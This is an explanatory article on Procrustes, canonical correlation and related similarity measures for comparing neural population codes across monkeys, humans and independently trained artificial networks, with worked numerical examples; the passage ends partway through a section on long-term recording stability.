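# Procrustes and canonical correlation alignment: comparing neural population codes across animals and across independently trained AI models

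## Comparing two populations of neurons that have no known one-to-one match

Procrustes analysis and canonical correlation analysis (CCA) are statistical methods for comparing two sets of measurements made under the same conditions. Neuroscientists use them to test whether two brains represent a movement or an image in the same way, and machine-learning researchers use them to compare artificial neural networks. Both methods fit a linear map that brings one system's activity as close as possible to the other's, and the analyst then measures how well the two match. Researchers call this fitting "alignment", which is unrelated to making AI systems follow human aims.

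### Two monkeys, one reach

Safaie, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *Preserved neural dynamics across animals performing similar behaviour*, analysed recordings from the motor cortex of monkeys that had practised a reaching task for months. Each monkey held a handle that moved a cursor on a screen. One of eight targets, spaced evenly around a circle, appeared. After a tone, the monkey had one second to move the cursor to the target, where it had to hold still to earn a sip of liquid. Grids of 96 electrodes recorded about 117 units per session from one monkey and about 85 from another monkey's right hemisphere. A unit is one neuron, or one electrode channel where the researchers could not separate the neurons near it.

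Two monkeys can make nearly the same movement, but nobody can say which neuron in one corresponds to a given neuron in the other. Dabagia, Kording and Dyer (2022), in *Comparing high-dimensional neural recordings by aligning their low-dimensional latent representations*, call this the problem of correspondence. The problem is partly technical, since experimenters mostly can't choose which cells their electrodes pick up. It may also be partly permanent, because two individuals might not have identical neurons to pair.

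Although the neurons have no known match, recordings from the two brains can be lined up by what each animal was doing at the time. Safaie and colleagues took 15 reaches to each of the eight targets, cut out the 450 milliseconds around the start of each movement, and divided that window into 30-millisecond steps, which gives about 1,800 moments. Each monkey's response matrix has a row for each moment and a column for each unit, and its entries are firing rates. Row 700 stands for the same stage of a reach to the same target in both matrices, but column 12 stands for a different, unrelated unit in each. The methods that follow therefore rely on the match between rows.

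Each row of a table is the population code for one moment, meaning the pattern of activity across many neurons. Some rows are close to each other and others are far apart, and these relations are preserved from one brain to another even though the neurons are different. *Progressively shifting patterns of co-modulation among premotor cortex neurons* gives an example from monkeys making reaching movements. In both brains, activity for the target at 0° was closer to activity for the target at 45° than to activity for the target at 180°.

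### The same problem in artificial networks

Researchers can read out every unit in an artificial network, an advantage over animal recordings that Barrett, Morcos and Macke emphasize in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018), a review of methods that neuroscience and machine learning might share. But this access doesn't show which units in two networks correspond. In *Convergent Learning* (2015), Li, Yosinski and colleagues trained four image classifiers with the same architecture on the same pictures, changing only the random starting weights. The four reached nearly equal accuracies, between 58.65 and 58.84 per cent, yet unit 12 in one network had no reason to resemble unit 12 in the next. A unit's number is arbitrary, because shuffling the units within a layer, and their outgoing connections to match, produces a network that computes exactly the same function.

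Reordering the units of one network only partly aligns it with another. When Li and colleagues searched the first layer of a second network for the best match to each unit, the best pairs had correlations near 1 but the worst had correlations of around 0.3, so some units had no single counterpart.

Matching rows is simpler for artificial networks than for animals. Two networks can receive exactly the same image, so their rows match exactly. A monkey never makes quite the same reach twice, so experimenters have to match rows between animals by sorting trials and aligning them in time.

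### Reducing a hundred neurons to ten dimensions

Each row is a point in a space with one axis per unit, so the first monkey's space has 117 axes. As the arm moves, the point traces a path. Because neurons excite and inhibit one another, their activity tends to rise and fall together, and most of the variation lies in far fewer than 117 dimensions.

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds those few. It picks the direction along which the points vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures the most remaining variance, and so on. Each direction is a weighted mixture of units. Safaie and colleagues kept the first ten, which captured about 60 per cent of the variance, and they call the path of activity within those ten dimensions the latent dynamics. They discarded the other 40 per cent before making any comparison. Some of it is surely noise, but some may be real activity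 found in only one animal.

PCA also makes the tables the same width. Both monkeys now have ten columns, where one had 117 and the other 85. But the first component in one monkey doesn't necessarily correspond to the first component in the other. Dabagia and colleagues illustrate the problem with a toy population of five neurons. They replace the second neuron's activity with random noise, as if the cell had died or slipped away from its electrode, and run PCA again. The resulting picture has the same structure as before but a different orientation. When two patterns of activity carry nearly equal variance, a small change in a few neurons can swap their order. Each animal's ten dimensions therefore have their own coordinates, and comparing them still requires finding a map between the two.

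### A ladder of allowed maps

A similarity score depends on which maps the analyst allows between the two tables. The score is invariant to a change if making that change to one of the tables leaves the score the same. Some invariance is necessary. Williams, Kornblith and colleagues (2021) point out in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* that if you shuffle a table's columns and subtract the result from the original, the difference is almost never zero, even though only the order of the neurons has changed. They instead choose a set of allowed maps, find the one that brings the two tables closest, and measure the difference that remains. Two codes then count as the same if some allowed map turns one exactly into the other.

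A made-up example with a two-unit network and three pictures shows how much depends on the choice. The numbers in parentheses are the two units' responses minus their responses to the cat.

| Change to the code | Cat | Dog | Truck | Distance, cat to dog | Distance, cat to truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | (0, 1) | (3, 0) | 1 | 3 |
| Swap the units | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 3) | 1 | 3 |
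| Rotate by 45° | (0, 0) | (−0.7, 0.7) | (2.1, 2.1) | 1 | 3 |
| Divide unit 1 by three | (0, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |

The strictest policy is to allow only reordering of the units, as in the swap. If one network has a unit that responds to trucks but not to dogs, the other must have one too for their codes to count as identical.

Allowing rotations, which here usually include reflections, removes that requirement. After the 45° turn, both units respond to both the truck and the dog, so neither is a "truck unit" anymore. The rotation still preserves every distance between pictures and every angle. Procrustes analysis uses this set of maps.

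The loosest of these policies, which CCA uses, allows any invertible linear map, meaning any recombination of the units that a second linear map can undo. Under this policy, the last row of the table also counts as the same code, although the truck has moved from three times as far away as the dog to exactly as far. The policy ignores the sizes of the different directions and preserves only the information that a weighted sum of units can extract, since any weighted sum available from one code is available from the other with different weights.

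A relabelling is a special kind of rotation, and a rotation is a special kind of invertible linear map, so allowing a broader class of maps can only reduce the leftover difference or leave it unchanged. Good agreement after relabelling alone is therefore a much stronger finding than equally good agreement after an arbitrary linear map. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) also orders the measures in current use by strictness, from near one-to-one matching of units, through Procrustes, to linear prediction of one system from the other. Linear prediction depends on direction, so system A may predict system B better than B predicts A.

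Every invertible linear map amounts to a rotation, then a stretch along the axes, then another rotation. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) shows that, as a result, a measure unaffected by rotations and by separate rescaling of individual units is unaffected by every invertible linear map. Allowing the whole population to be rescaled by one common factor doesn't have this consequence. Most measures are unaffected by such a rescaling and by any constant shift.

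### Where the two methods came from

Both methods originated outside neuroscience. The statistician Harold Hotelling set out CCA in *Relations Between Two Sets of Variates* (1936). His examples include marksmen who fire side by side in the same wind, and people who take mental tests and have their bodies measured. He wanted to find relations between the two sets of measurements that do not change when someone linearly recombines the measurements within either set. Suppose one researcher records a person's shoulder height and the distance from the shoulder to the top of the head, and another records shoulder height and full height. The second pair is a linear recombination of the first, and Hotelling thought, reasonably, that the link between body and mind should not depend on which pair the researcher recorded.

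Procrustes analysis developed in psychometrics, the statistics of mental testing, where researchers often had to rotate one table of numbers to fit another. In 1966 Peter Schönemann published a general solution for finding the rotation that minimizes the sum of squared errors. A 1952 solution did not cover tables in which some columns were redundant combinations of others. The method is named after the bandit of Greek myth who stretched his victims or cut off their limbs to make them fit his bed, although the rotation-only version does not stretch or cut the data.

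Researchers in neuroscience and machine learning adopted both methods decades later. Barrett and colleagues recommended CCA for comparing networks, noting that the two populations may have different numbers of neurons. Williams and colleagues took Procrustes distances from the mathematics of shape, where the same formulas compare sets of landmarks on objects. Using CCA also means accepting Hotelling's assumption that the choice of measurements is a convenience. This is obviously true for shoulder heights, but it is much less clear for the relative strength of a brain's activity patterns.

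### What a reusable decoder still needs from a new animal

A decoder is a program that turns neural activity into a prediction, such as where the hand is going. In the work on monkeys, a decoder trained on one animal runs on another without being refitted, but the procedure as a whole still requires some fitting to the new animal.

*From monkeys to humans* (Rizzoglio, Altan and colleagues, 2023) shows how CCA can make a decoder trained on one monkey work on another. The monkeys pushed against a fixed box with the wrist to steer a cursor to one of eight targets while electrodes recorded activity in the motor cortex and arm muscles. The researchers used PCA to reduce one monkey's neural activity to 13 dimensions, trained a decoder to predict its muscle activity from them, and froze the decoder. The decoder failed when they gave it a second monkey's 13 dimensions directly. They then ran CCA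 on both monkeys' data, which produced a linear map for each animal. Applying the second monkey's map to its activity, followed by the inverse of the first monkey's map, put that activity in the coordinates the decoder was trained on. The frozen decoder then gave accurate predictions.

The decoder's weights never changed, but the map is specific to that pair of animals, and a third animal would need another. Fitting the map took 96 trials from each monkey, 12 per target. The rows of the two recordings also had to correspond in time, so the researchers cut the recordings into trials, sorted the trials by target and joined them end to end.

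They then did the same with a man whose hand was paralysed, using nine trials per target in which he tried to push in the direction of a moving cursor. Because his implant was in the opposite hemisphere from the monkeys', they mirrored the target labels. They also chose a stretch of each trial to suit the monkeys' timing. CCA relies on these human judgements about which moment in one subject corresponds to which moment in another. The practical advantage is that the procedure did not require recordings of the man's own muscle activity, which paralysis makes useless for training a decoder.

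Matching behaviour across animals is harder when the task is less constrained. For monkeys that reached to random locations, Safaie and colleagues sorted the movements into 72 possible kinds by starting point and direction, then paired similar movements across animals. At most 29 kinds had enough pairs to keep.

Larger decoders, pretrained on recordings from many sessions, need less fitting to a new recording, but they still need some. *Generalizable, real-time neural decoding with hybrid state-space models* (2025) describes a procedure called unit identification. The researchers freeze the pretrained network, give each neuron in the new recording a new list of numbers to represent it, and train only those lists and a similar one for the session, typically under 1 per cent of all the parameters. In *Leveraging unlabelled data for generalizable neural population decoding* (2026), Mao, Krishna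 and colleagues tried this on a monkey absent from the pretraining data. In the harder, random-target sessions, their models adjusted fewer than 18,000 parameters and did as well as earlier models that adjusted more than 7.6 million. The procedure still requires training on the new animal and, unlike CCA, uses records of that animal's movements.

Some methods don't need paired trials. Dabagia and colleagues describe one that searches for the rotation that best aligns the overall cloud of activity in one recording with the cloud in the other. This method is also fitted to the new subject's data, and it works only if the clouds have similar and distinctive shapes. For instance, eight identical clusters spaced evenly around a circle would look the same after every 45° turn, so it would be impossible to tell from the cloud which cluster belonged to which target.

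### Which differences should count

Kornblith and colleagues asked what similarity should be invariant to, and the field has argued about it since. *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (2026) describes the whole methodological debate as one about invariance, on the grounds that there is no outside standard for a good similarity score, so researchers can only test a measure against controls inside the comparison itself.

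In the truck example, a later stage of the network that reads the code through adjustable weights could undo the shrinking by multiplying unit 1 by three, which is a reason to call the original and shrunken codes the same. But a network in training learns fastest from the directions with the most variance. Shrinking unit 1 changes which directions those are, so the two codes may not be interchangeable for a network that has yet to learn its weights. A biologist who wants to know what a particular type of cell does will also care about the rotation, since it eliminated the truck unit.

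Alex Williams notes in The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics* that a recent review counted well over 30 methods in use, and he advises neuroscientists to report several because no single number will serve every purpose. That seems right, but when two codes score high under CCA and low under Procrustes, readers can't tell from the scores alone whether the stretching that CCA ignores matters, so they still have to decide that themselves.

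## How Procrustes analysis and canonical correlation analysis work

This made-up example is small enough to work through both algorithms by hand. Three networks, X, B and C, each have two units and receive the same four inputs. Each entry is a unit's response to one input minus that unit's average response, so some entries are negative.

| Input | X | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0) | (1.41, 1.41) | (1, 0) |
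| 2 | (−2, 0) | (−1.41, −1.41) | (−1, 0) |
| 3 | (0, 1) | (−0.71, 0.71) | (0, 2) |
| 4 | (0, −1) | (0.71, −0.71) | (0, −2) |

B is X rotated by 45°. In both X and C, unit 1 separates input 1 from input 2 and unit 2 separates input 3 from input 4, but the larger responses come from unit 1 in X and from unit 2 in C.

### Finding the best rotation

Procrustes analysis finds the rotation Q that minimizes ‖X − BQ‖², the sum of squared differences between matching entries of the matrices X and BQ.

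The analyst first centres each table by subtracting each column's mean, so that differences in units' resting rates don't worsen the match. The example tables are already centred.

Next, the analyst builds the cross-product matrix, XᵀB. For each pair of units, one from X and one from B, the analyst multiplies their columns entry by entry and adds up the products. Pairs of units that respond alike get a large positive number.

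| | B, unit 1 | B, unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| X, unit 1 | 5.66 | 5.66 |
| X, unit 2 | −1.41 | 1.41 |

This small matrix holds everything the search needs, because expanding the square gives

‖X − BQ‖² = ‖X‖² + ‖B‖² − 2 trace(XᵀBQ),

where ‖X‖² is the sum of the squared entries of X, and the trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Turning a table doesn't change its sum of squares, so the only way to shrink the difference is to make the trace larger.

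The singular value decomposition finds the largest possible trace in one step. It factors any matrix as USVᵀ, where U and V are rotations and S has non-negative numbers, the singular values, on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Substituting this factorization for XᵀB turns the trace into a sum of the diagonal entries of VᵀQU, weighted by the singular values. VᵀQU is itself a rotation, so none of its entries can exceed 1. The sum is therefore largest when every diagonal entry equals 1, which happens when Q = VUᵀ, and its maximum is the sum of the singular values.

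This solution comes from Schönemann's 1966 paper *A generalized solution of the orthogonal procrustes problem*, and Williams and colleagues give the proof above in their supplement. The lemma in that supplement prints the rotation as UVᵀ, but the proof correctly arrives at VUᵀ. For X and B, using UVᵀ would turn B another 45° away from X instead of turning it back.

For X and B, the singular values are 8 and 2, which add up to 10. Both tables have a sum of squares of 10, so the squared residual is 10 + 10 − 20 = 0, a perfect match. For X and C, the cross-product matrix has 4 in both diagonal entries and 0 elsewhere. Its singular values are both 4, so the squared residual is 10 + 10 − 16 = 4, and the best alignment uses no rotation.

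Procrustes analysis doesn't use a quarter turn in that last case because it compares row with row. A quarter turn would put C's four points exactly on top of X's four points, but it would also put inputs 3 and 4 where inputs 1 and 2 belong.

An analyst who wants to allow only relabelling of units can start from the same cross-product matrix and choose one entry from each row and each column to maximise their sum. This is the linear assignment problem. For X and B the largest sum is 5.66 + 1.41 = 7.07, compared with 10 for a rotation. Standard algorithms for both problems take time that grows with the cube of the number of units, so speed is no reason to prefer one over the other.

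Reflections matter because swapping two units produces a mirror image, which rotation alone cannot undo. Without reflections, X would match a copy of itself with the units swapped at only 0.60, where 1 is a perfect match.

### From a residual to a score

A squared residual of 4 means little by itself, since doubling every response in both tables would make it 16. The usual remedy is to divide the sum of the singular values by the product of the two tables' sizes. For X and C this gives 8 / (√10 × √10) = 0.80, the cosine of the angle between the two tables when each is treated as one long list of numbers. That angle, about 37°, is a shape distance. The unscaled residual, √4 = 2, is another, but it also counts differences in overall size.

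Other papers compute different scores from the same fit. Crosilla, in *Procrustes Analysis and Geodetic Sciences*, describes a version from 1970 that also fits an overall scaling factor. Applied to X and C, it shrinks C to 0.8 of its size and explains 64 per cent (0.80 squared) of X's sum of squares. *Platonic representation of foundation machine learning interatomic potentials*, which compares AI models that predict forces between atoms, divides the squared residual by the two tables' combined sum of squares and subtracts the result from 1. That also gives 0.80 for X and C, but if every response in C were three times as large, the score would fall to 0.48 unless the tables were first brought to a common size. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) avoids this problem by centring each table and scaling it to unit size before fitting. Because the same fit can score 0.80 or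 0.64, comparing Procrustes scores across papers requires checking which formula each one used.

### Whitening first, then rotating

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment*, define canonical correlation analysis (CCA) as a search for a weighted sum of each system's units such that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible across the inputs. The search then repeats for new pairs of sums, each sum uncorrelated with the earlier ones from the same system, until there are as many pairs as units in the smaller system. The correlations of these pairs are the canonical correlations.

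A correlation doesn't depend on how large either signal is, so faint patterns of activity can count as much as strong ones. Whitening makes this explicit by multiplying the centred table X by (XᵀX)^(−1/2), the inverse square root of its cross-product matrix. In the resulting table, every direction has the same variance and no two columns correlate.

In the example, whitening divides X's unit 1 by √8 and its unit 2 by √2. For C, it divides unit 1 by √2 and unit 2 by √8. Both tables then have the rows (0.71, 0), (−0.71, 0), (0, 0.71) and (0, −0.71), so whitening has removed the difference between them before they are compared.

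The analyst then applies Procrustes analysis to the whitened tables, forming their cross-product matrix and taking its singular value decomposition. The singular values are now the canonical correlations, and for X and C both are 1. This works because all weighted sums of a whitened table with unit-length weights have the same variance, so the sums that correlate most are also those that overlap most, and the singular values measure overlap. Multiplying U by X's whitening matrix and V by the other table's gives the weights for the original units.

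Software often replaces whitening with a QR factorisation, which builds perpendicular columns of equal length out of the original ones. *Large-scale electrophysiology and deep learning reveal distorted neural signal dynamics*, a study of hearing loss in animals, used a standard routine that does this. Kornblith and colleagues explain that the two methods give the same result because any two such sets of columns built from the same table differ only by a rotation, which does not change the singular values.

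CCA returns a list of correlations, which the analyst has to condense into a single score. The mean and the mean of the squares are both common, but they can differ noticeably. For example, correlations of 0.9 and 0.1 average 0.50, while their squares average 0.41. The hearing-loss study instead weighted each correlation by how much of the original recordings its pair of directions could reconstruct, which restores some of the information about size that whitening removed. Two variants from machine learning, SVCCA and projection-weighted CCA, also reduce the influence of low-variance directions.

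If one direction in a recording has a hundredth of the standard deviation of another, whitening enlarges it a hundredfold relative to the other, along with any noise it contains. If one unit is an exact linear combination of others, some direction has no variance, and the inverse square root of the covariance matrix, which whitening requires, doesn't exist.

### Partial whitening

Williams and colleagues join the two methods by whitening only part of the way. They multiply the centred table by

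αI + (1 − α)(XᵀX)^(−1/2),

where I is the identity matrix, which changes nothing, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that the analyst picks. They then run Procrustes analysis on the result. At α = 1 there is no whitening and the method is ordinary Procrustes analysis. At α = 0 the whitening is complete and the cosine equals the mean canonical correlation. For X and C the score falls from 1 at α = 0 to 0.90 at α = 0.5 and 0.80 at α = 1.

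Scores at values of α between 0 and 1 depend on the units of measurement. Suppose the entries of X and C are spike counts per 100 milliseconds. Converting them to spikes per second multiplies every entry by ten and lowers the score at α = 0.5 from 0.90 to 0.82. The supplement also contains a second formula, based on an older technique called ridge regularisation, which multiplies the table by ((1 − α)XᵀX + αI)^(−1/2). The two formulas agree at α = 0 and α = 1, but at α = 0.5 the second gives 0.99 for the original tables, compared with 0.90 for the first. A paper that reports a partly whitened score should therefore state the formula and any rescaling as well as α.

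### Comparing the inputs with one another instead

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) and representational similarity analysis (RSA) handle the missing match between units differently. Both methods first describe each system separately, in a table with a row and a column for every input. The columns no longer represent units, so the units don't need to be paired.

For linear CKA, the common version, that table is XXᵀ. Each entry is the sum of products of the responses to two inputs, and it is large when the two evoke similar patterns. The score is the cosine between the two systems' tables. Kornblith and colleagues show that it can also be written with the cross-product matrices used above:

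CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖).

The numerator of this fraction is the sum of the squared singular values of XᵀY, while Procrustes analysis uses the sum of the singular values without squaring them. For X and C, the numerator is 16 + 16 = 32 and the denominator is √68 × √68 = 68, so CKA is 0.47.

Harvey, Larsen and Williams (2023), in *Duality of Bures and Shape Distances with Implications for Comparing Neural Representations*, prove that the Procrustes cosine equals the normalized Bures similarity, which can be computed directly from XXᵀ and YYᵀ without finding a rotation. The important difference between Procrustes and CKA is therefore not that Procrustes fits a map and CKA doesn't. The normalized Bures similarity is closely related to fidelity, which physicists use to measure how distinguishable two quantum states are.

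The scores differ in how heavily they weight variance. The two units in X have sums of squares of 8 and 2, and those in C have 2 and 8. CKA is the cosine between the lists (8, 2) and (2, 8). The Procrustes cosine uses their square roots, (2.83, 1.41) and (1.41, 2.83), and CCA replaces all four numbers with 1. The lists are this simple only because X and C share their axes, but the same difference in weighting holds in general. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes the canonical correlations as singular values of the whitened cross-covariance, and linear CKA as the normalised size of the cross-covariance without whitening.

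CKA and Procrustes scores can therefore differ widely. Harvey, Larsen and Williams found two- to threefold gaps in simulations with random matrices, and their mathematical bounds on the gap loosen as the number of dimensions grows.

RSA is a family of measures. *ReSi* (2024), a benchmark of similarity measures, defines each one by two functions. The first fills in a table of similarities or dissimilarities between inputs for each system, and the second compares the two tables. A popular combination fills the tables with distances and compares them with Spearman's rank correlation, which uses only the order of the distances. If two codes have identical tables of ordinary straight-line distances, some rotation and shift turns one code into the other, so RSA and Procrustes both score the codes as a perfect match.

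CCA and the rank correlation between pairwise distances can disagree strongly about codes that don't match exactly. In X, the squared distance is 16 between inputs 1 and 2, 4 between inputs 3 and 4, and 5 for the other four pairs. In C, the 16 and the 4 are swapped. This reverses the order of the distances, so the rank correlation is −1 even though CCA scores the two codes as identical. Four of the six distances are tied, which exaggerates the size of the disagreement but not its direction.

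*An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment* (Williams, 2025) shows that one version of RSA is equivalent to linear CKA. This version uses squared distances, adjusts each distance table so that every row and column sums to zero, and compares the tables by their cosine. It gives 0.47 for X and C. Leaving out the adjustment gives 0.61, because distances are never negative and two lists of non-negative numbers always look somewhat alike. With three inputs and two units, the unadjusted score can't go below a third. The proof doesn't cover the version of RSA that uses rank correlation.

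| Score | X and B | X and C | Differences it ignores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine after best relabelling | 0.71 | 0.80 | Order of the units |
| Procrustes cosine | 1 | 0.80 | Any rotation |
| Linear CKA | 1 | 0.47 | Any rotation |
| RSA, rank correlation of distances | 1 | −1 | Any rotation, and any change that keeps the distances in order |
| Mean canonical correlation | 1 | 1 | Any invertible linear map |

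Like most measures, all five are also unaffected by overall size and constant shifts. X and B score 0.71 because each of B's units responds to all four inputs, while each of X's responds to only two. The measures that give a score of 1 in that column are insensitive to this difference. In the other column, the mean canonical correlation does not reflect how variance is divided between the inputs. X has four times as much variance separating inputs 1 and 2 as separating inputs 3 and 4, while C has the reverse.

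Relabelling reverses the ranking, putting C closer to X than B is. Procrustes and CKA, by contrast, ignore the same changes, so their scores of 0.80 and 0.47 differ only because of the arithmetic. The Procrustes score is therefore no better evidence of a shared code than the CKA score.

None of the five measures uses distances along a curved surface. *Geometry-Aware Similarity Metrics for Neural Representations on Riemannian and Statistical Manifolds* (Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino, 2026) gives the example of a flat sheet and the same sheet rolled up like a Swiss roll. Rolling the sheet doesn't change distances measured along it, but Procrustes and CKA show a large difference between the two shapes because they use straight-line distances through the surrounding space.

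### What the weighting means for a readout

Asking what another brain area, or another layer, could do with the code gives a reason to choose between these weightings. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024) derive CKA and CCA from that question in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*. They assign each input a random target value and, for each system, find the weighted sum of its units that best predicts those values, called the best linear readout. They then measure how well the two readouts' outputs agree and average over many random targets.

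Some penalty has to keep the weights from growing without limit, and the type of penalty determines the resulting measure. If large weights are penalised, as they might be in a brain that has to build and maintain strong synapses, the average agreement, once normalised, is linear CKA. If only large outputs are penalised, it is the mean squared canonical correlation. In the example, a readout that separates input 1 from input 2 gets a strong signal from X and a weak one from C. It can use larger weights to make up the difference only if the penalty applies to outputs alone.

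This argument lets readers choose between CCA and CKA based on their question rather than on taste. CCA suits questions about what information a system contains, while CKA suits questions about what a readout with limited weights would mostly pick up. The argument covers only linear readouts and treats all targets as equally important, although no animal treats them that way.

Procrustes distance is stricter than either average. A small Procrustes distance guarantees that the readouts will be close on average, but the converse holds only when a few directions account for most of the variance.

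### Why rotations give a true distance

Researchers who compare many systems often want to cluster them, and for that the scores should behave like distances. In particular, they should obey the triangle inequality, which means that the distance between two codes is never greater than the sum of their distances to a third.

Williams and colleagues prove that Procrustes distances obey the triangle inequality, so the distance between codes X and Y is never more than the distance from X to Z plus the distance from Z to Y. In the proof, one rotation best fits Y to Z and a second best fits Z to X. Applying both to Y in turn is also a rotation, but it may not be the best fit of Y to X, so the Procrustes distance between X and Y is at most the distance from X to the twice-rotated Y. By the ordinary triangle inequality, that distance is at most the distance from X to the rotated Z plus the distance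 from the rotated Z to the twice-rotated Y. The first of these is the Procrustes distance between X and Z. The second is the Procrustes distance between Z and Y, because applying the second rotation to both Z and the once-rotated Y doesn't change the distance between them.

The proof relies on rotations forming a group and preserving distances. Forming a group means that doing nothing counts as a rotation, every rotation can be undone by another, and two rotations in a row make a third. Relabellings have both properties, so the same proof covers them. Invertible linear maps form a group but don't preserve distances, since a map that shrinks both codes can make any difference between them arbitrarily small. CCA avoids this problem by doing all its stretching in the whitening step and allowing only rotations in the fit that follows.

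Even so, the scores that papers usually report can break the rule. Papers commonly turn a similarity into a dissimilarity by subtracting it from 1. A fourth code, M, with rows (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), lies halfway between X and C. Its Procrustes cosine with each of them is 0.95, so the dissimilarities from X to M and from M to C add up to 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.10, but the dissimilarity between X and C is 1 − 0.80 = 0.20. CKA also breaks the rule on these three codes, with a sum of 0.29 through M and a direct dissimilarity of 0.53. For codes with a single unit, the canonical correlation is the absolute value of the ordinary correlation. Two such codes can each have a correlation of 0.87 with a third but only 0.50 with each other, which gives dissimilarities of 0.13, 0.13 and 0.50 and breaks the rule again.

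Using the angle whose cosine is the score fixes all three. The angles from X to M and from M to C are each 18.4°, and the angle from X to C is 36.9°, exactly their sum.

These failures also occur in real data. Williams and colleagues compared 48 regions of the mouse brain using 1 minus the Procrustes cosine, and 17 of the 1,128 pairs of regions broke the triangle inequality with at least one other region. With RSA using rank correlations, 14 pairs did. Among image-recognition networks, about 10 per cent of 100,000 sampled pairs broke it. The practical effect was modest but visible. Trees that grouped the brain regions by similarity using the uncorrected score were only about 85 per cent like those built using the angle. Switching to the angle takes one line of code, so there's little reason not to do it before clustering, though it doesn't make the measure better at detecting the differences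 that matter.

### Tables of different widths

The formula X − YQ with a square Q requires tables X and Y to have the same number of columns. If they don't, Williams and colleagues suggest either reducing both tables to the same number of principal components or adding columns of zeros to the narrower one.

Studies of animals mostly use principal components, as Safaie and colleagues did. *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap*, which compares artificial networks with monkeys, also keeps ten, and summarises the ten canonical correlations by the area under their curve. Running CCA after this reduction makes the score invariant to fewer transformations of the original activity. Any invertible linear map of the ten components leaves the canonical correlations unchanged, but principal component analysis depends on the scale of each neuron's activity, so doubling one neuron's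 firing rates can change which ten components are kept and therefore the score.

Neither Procrustes analysis nor CCA needs the two tables to have the same number of units. The cross-product matrix of a 117-unit table and an 85-unit table has 117 rows and 85 columns, and its singular values can be computed as usual. Harvey and colleagues showed in 2023 that the sum of these singular values gives a Procrustes distance that still obeys the triangle inequality. CCA returns 85 correlations. Padding the smaller table with zeros also works for Procrustes analysis, because it leaves every distance between inputs unchanged, but it is useless for CCA, because a column of zeros has no variance to whiten. Differences in unit count don't affect CKA and RSA, which compare tables with one row and one column per input.

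Unequal widths can produce surprising scores, though. Deleting unit 2 from C raises its Procrustes cosine with X from 0.80 to 0.89 and its CKA from 0.47 to 0.97, while CCA returns a single correlation of 1. The match improves because unit 2 was strong where X is weak, so deleting it removed most of the disagreement. But the remaining column no longer distinguishes input 3 from input 4.

For image networks, the analyst must also decide what a column is. A convolutional layer applies the same set of filters, called channels, at every position in the image, so its output is a grid. One option is to give each image a single row, with a column for every combination of channel and position. A layer with 128 channels on a 32-by-32 grid then has 131,072 columns, and the fitted rotation can mix positions freely. When Williams and colleagues tried this on toy images of handwritten digits, the measure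 treated images with scrambled pixels as equivalent to intact ones.

The alternative is to give every position in every image its own row and keep only the 128 channels as columns, so that the rotation can mix channels but not positions. One drawback is that two codes now count as different even if they match except for a sideways shift of the whole grid. The analyst can also search for the best shift, but Williams and colleagues found that it was usually close to zero and dropped the search.

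## The case that animals of one species share a population code

Two monkeys of the same species can reach for a target in much the same way, even though their neurons differ in shape and in how their receptors are distributed. Safaie and colleagues favour the explanation that brains growing under the same constraints arrive at the same solution, rather than each developing its own independently. A genome can't specify every synapse, but it can specify rules for building a circuit, and they propose that circuits built by the same rules tend to produce the same patterns of activity across the population. If so, when two animals of one species do the same thing, their latent dynamics should follow the same course, even though different neurons produce them.

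If this is right, pairs of animals that move more alike should have better-matched dynamics. The dynamics should also match in older parts of the brain beneath the cortex, and while the animals are still planning a movement.

### Hyperalignment of human brain scans

Researchers who scan human brains met a similar problem years earlier. Functional MRI tracks blood oxygen in small cubes of tissue called voxels. Software can warp one brain's anatomy to line up its folds with another's, but the fine pattern of responses within a region still differs from person to person. James Haxby and colleagues introduced hyperalignment in 2011 to deal with this. *Hyperalignment*, a 2020 review, describes the goal as a common space in which the same stimulus evokes nearly the same pattern in everybody, and a separate transformation maps each person's voxels into it. *Through their eyes*, a study of decoding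 from brain scans, describes the axes of that space as ways of responding to stimuli that people have in common. Two people can therefore share an axis even if it corresponds to different voxels in each.

The transformation is a Procrustes rotation, and *Modeling Semantic Encoding in a Common Neural Representational Space* describes how to fit one for a group. Everyone watches the same nature documentary, so each moment of the film gives a matching row in every participant's data. The analyst picks one participant as the reference, rotates a second participant's data onto the reference data and averages the two. The analyst then rotates each remaining participant's data onto the average in turn, updating the average each time. In a second pass, the analyst rotates everyone's data onto this average and averages again to get the final template. The researchers estimated the rotations from three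 of the film's four runs and applied them to the fourth. *A cortical surface template for human neuroscience* likewise used the first half of a film for fitting and the second half for testing.

The result depends on what people watched. *Task-guided cross-subject latent alignment* (2026) compared Procrustes maps on 872 images that all the participants had seen and on 128 that only some of them had seen. The maps matched people less well on the 128, which the researchers attributed to dimensions that the shared images had not revealed. A set of eight reaches is far less varied than a film or 872 photographs, so maps between monkeys are presumably more prone to this problem.

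### One monkey over two years

Each voxel in a brain scan pools many neurons, so scans couldn't show whether populations of individual neurons match. Gallego, Perich and colleagues studied that question within single animals in *Long-term stability of cortical population dynamics underlying consistent behavior* (2020). An implanted electrode array picks up different neurons as the weeks pass, while the monkey keeps reaching in the same way. Their data cover 137 days of recording from six monkeys, over spans of three weeks to about two years. The arrays were in the premotor cortex, which helps plan movements, the primary motor cortex, which drives them, and a part of the somatosensory cortex that receives feedback from skin and muscles.

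Recording about a hundred neurons out of millions is a linear operation on the whole population's activity, and so is principal component analysis. A linear map should therefore be enough to align two days' recordings if the whole population's dynamics stay the same. If the dynamics change nonlinearly, no linear map will align the recordings, and the canonical correlations will stay low.

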